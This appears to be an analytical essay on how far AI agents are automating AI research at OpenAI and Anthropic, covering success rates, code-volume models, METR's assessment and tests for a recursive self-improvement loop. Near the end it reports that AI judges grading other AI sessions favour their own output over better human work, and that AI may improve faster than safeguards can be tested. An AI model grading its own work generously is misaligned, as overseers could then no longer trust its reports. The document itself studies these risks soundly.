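OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens by type of research work. In January 2026, most went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of the tokens. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical support from other teams, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong.

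To measure how often agents succeed, OpenAI had another agent review past sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

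By November, agents were finishing 46% of delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen says the agents did this without human help.

Standard tests suggest much longer horizons. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, meaning the length of test task it could complete half the time. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that agents' horizon on real research is at most a quarter of their horizon on tests. If the gap stays constant, it only delays automation. A fourfold to eightfold gap means a delay of two or three doublings of the horizon, or 9 to 13 months at the recent pace. If horizons on real research also grow more slowly, Tadepalli's capability returns are too high.

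Success rates also vary greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate for complex coding on inference software, which runs trained models. That failure rate significantly weakens the feedback from copying, because more efficient inference is the most direct way for copies to free computing power for more copies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting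 the same speedup in real training.

Another Anthropic experiment came closer to research by a group of copies. Several Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, or $180 per eight hours of agent time. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

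Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly, it also tested 127 moments when they had chosen well. In those cases, the models' answers were preferred only about 20% of the time. Claude seems good at catching some mistakes, but that isn't enough to replace the judgment of a researcher who usually chooses well.

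Anthropic's September figures are consistent with this. Claude led 26% of the research work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over, which the control test above gives reason to doubt.

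### Many more tokens and a few more experiments

Naam compares a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's tokens with a 1.6-fold rise in its experiments. The two figures have different denominators and depend heavily on their starting dates, so the gap between them is not good evidence that AI labor is almost useless.

OpenAI has reported that output tokens for the median active user in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. At that pace, a 124-fold rise would take a little over eight months. OpenAI also tracks the average number of experiments per active experimenter, which excludes people who run none. That record begins in January 2025, and the average was highest in August 2026.

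The 124-fold rise in token use is also so large mainly because researchers hardly used agents at the start. Suppose a researcher used 100,000 tokens a day in late 2025, worth at most an hour of human work by the METR-based measure. After a 124-fold rise, the researcher would use 12.4 million tokens a day, worth between one and a half and fifteen days of human work.

Even so, 124 times the tokens and 1.6 times the experiments would mean almost 80 times as many tokens per experiment. Some of those tokens go into writing code, watching runs and fixing infrastructure, which can improve an experiment without adding another. An extra experiment also needs chips, and OpenAI points out that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the 1.6-fold rise.

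An incident in August suggests that OpenAI had more experiments to run than its chips could handle. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early tests suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. When experiments are already waiting for chips, another thousand agents proposing more will mostly add to the backlog, unless they choose better experiments or reduce the computing power each one needs.

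The number of experiments also doesn't measure how well researchers choose them. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures such as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because the work hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. (Elsewhere it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would produce a different multiple because output began to rise in 2025.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

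Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how much faster research must have become for people to produce that much code. He defined the research speed-up as the factor by which all researchers would have to work faster, at everything, to be as productive without AI. His simplest model gives coding and other work equal weight:

research output = √(code × other work)

If AI increases code eightfold and does nothing for the rest, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

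One might expect this to depend heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa found that it hardly does, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly. Let c be how much faster AI makes an hour of coding. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the research speed-up is:

(½c^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, and a σ of one gives the simple model. For each value of σ, only one value of c leads people to produce exactly eight times as much code:

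| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time then spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and spend their time on other things. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extraordinarily fast, which also frees a lot of time. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding because it is so productive, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The larger speed-up at low σ and the greater share of time spent coding at high σ nearly cancel. If code and other work were needed in strictly fixed proportions, the amount of code could not have tripled, because eliminating coding time would only double the time for other work and so double the useful amount of code.

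The argument assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as valuable as a line in 2024. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as verbose, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the simple model gives a research speed-up of 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold and the speed-up 1.6.

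Kwa replied that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He still thinks the speed-up is probably above 2, with a best guess of 2.5, although others at METR disagree. His reply is weaker on code that nobody much needed. When code takes almost no effort to write, people build tools they would never have bothered with otherwise, and they may also code with AI because they enjoy it.

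Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments still need chips. Kwa used a rough formula in which progress depends on research labor to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.8, 2.5 or 1.6 times as fast makes progress 1.8, 1.7 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively. Under this formula, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

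In March 2026, Anthropic also surveyed 130 people on its research teams, whose median guess was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little faith in an earlier survey of this kind, criticizing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may not have become much better at judging how much it helps them.

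### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited them. METR received free tokens but no payment.

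METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

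Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same kind of data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone who saw only public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

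METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80% of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 90% of the old pace, and AI's share of that increase is 72% of the old pace. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches Kwa's best guess, though the ranges are so wide that the match may be luck. METR also thinks other factors influenced the first acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

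Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and its stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

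Anthropic's estimates show how much wording can matter. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds much slower than "about 2".

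### How progress can double without a self-sustaining loop

An AI-driven doubling of the pace of research is strong evidence that AI research labor makes a difference. But we can't infer from it whether r is above one, because any large addition of useful labor, even a one-time addition, speeds up research for a while.

If two developers with fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips each double their number of copies by reassigning chips that used to serve customers, both immediately make progress twice as fast. (This example sets λ and η to 1 in the research equation.) If r is 0.5 for the first developer and 2 for the second, then by the time software efficiency has doubled once, the first is back to its original pace, while the second is moving at 2.8 times its original pace. An evaluator measuring progress just after the change would find the same twofold speed-up at both.

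Anthropic and OpenAI are still adding research labor by buying more chips, moving more of them to agents and finding more tasks that agents can do. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but chips that run research agents supply labor even if they never train a model. Only the growth that comes from the agents' own discoveries is feedback from copying, and none of the published figures separate it from the rest.

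How the speed-up changes over time would be more informative than its size. Kwa's simple formula turns the three quarterly figures for Anthropic's code into research speed-ups of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, a rise of about 50% followed by one of less than 20%. The easy gains might have come first, or human code review, which Anthropic says has become a new bottleneck, might have started to slow people down. The smaller second rise might also mean nothing, since three quarters are far too few for a trend and new models don't arrive at even intervals. A similar series over several years, adjusted for chips and staff, would be much better evidence about the loop.

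METR looked for signs that progress would soon stop speeding up and, Lorica reports, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the most pessimistic estimates of how tightly experiment compute limits research, but the published version leaves out the bottleneck analysis. A year is also short enough that a developer with an r of 0.8 could easily keep accelerating throughout it by adding chips and handing more of its research to agents.

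### The evidence still missing

On November 30, AISI published its *Technical primer*, an introduction to the automation of AI research. The primer describes the speed and extent of automation as uncertain, gives reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up, and discusses what evidence governments and the public would need to track it. AISI worries that AI could improve faster than anyone can measure its abilities and test safeguards.

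Much of the current evidence comes from the companies being studied, and AI systems do some of the grading. OpenAI's success rates come from an agent that classifies other agents' work, and Claude judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Such judges may share the weaknesses of the systems they grade. When Epoch AI graded real work by hand, it found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. Having people grade a random sample of the same sessions would show whether the automated judges are too generous.

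The companies also measure different things. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up from about 26% six months earlier. That figure can't be compared with the 46% on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they take. OpenAI wants shared standards and says the law should require developers to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

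Even a complete set of standard activity measures would not show whether agents' efficiency gains lead to further gains in a self-sustaining loop, because tokens, code and experiments all rise when a developer buys more chips. A more direct test would give one group of agents the efficiency gains that earlier agents had found, and another group the older software. Both groups would get the same chips and the same research problems. If the first group found new gains faster, by enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding them, the loop would be sustaining itself, at least in that area of research. Developers could start with a small area, such as code for running models, where a test can measure each gain within hours.
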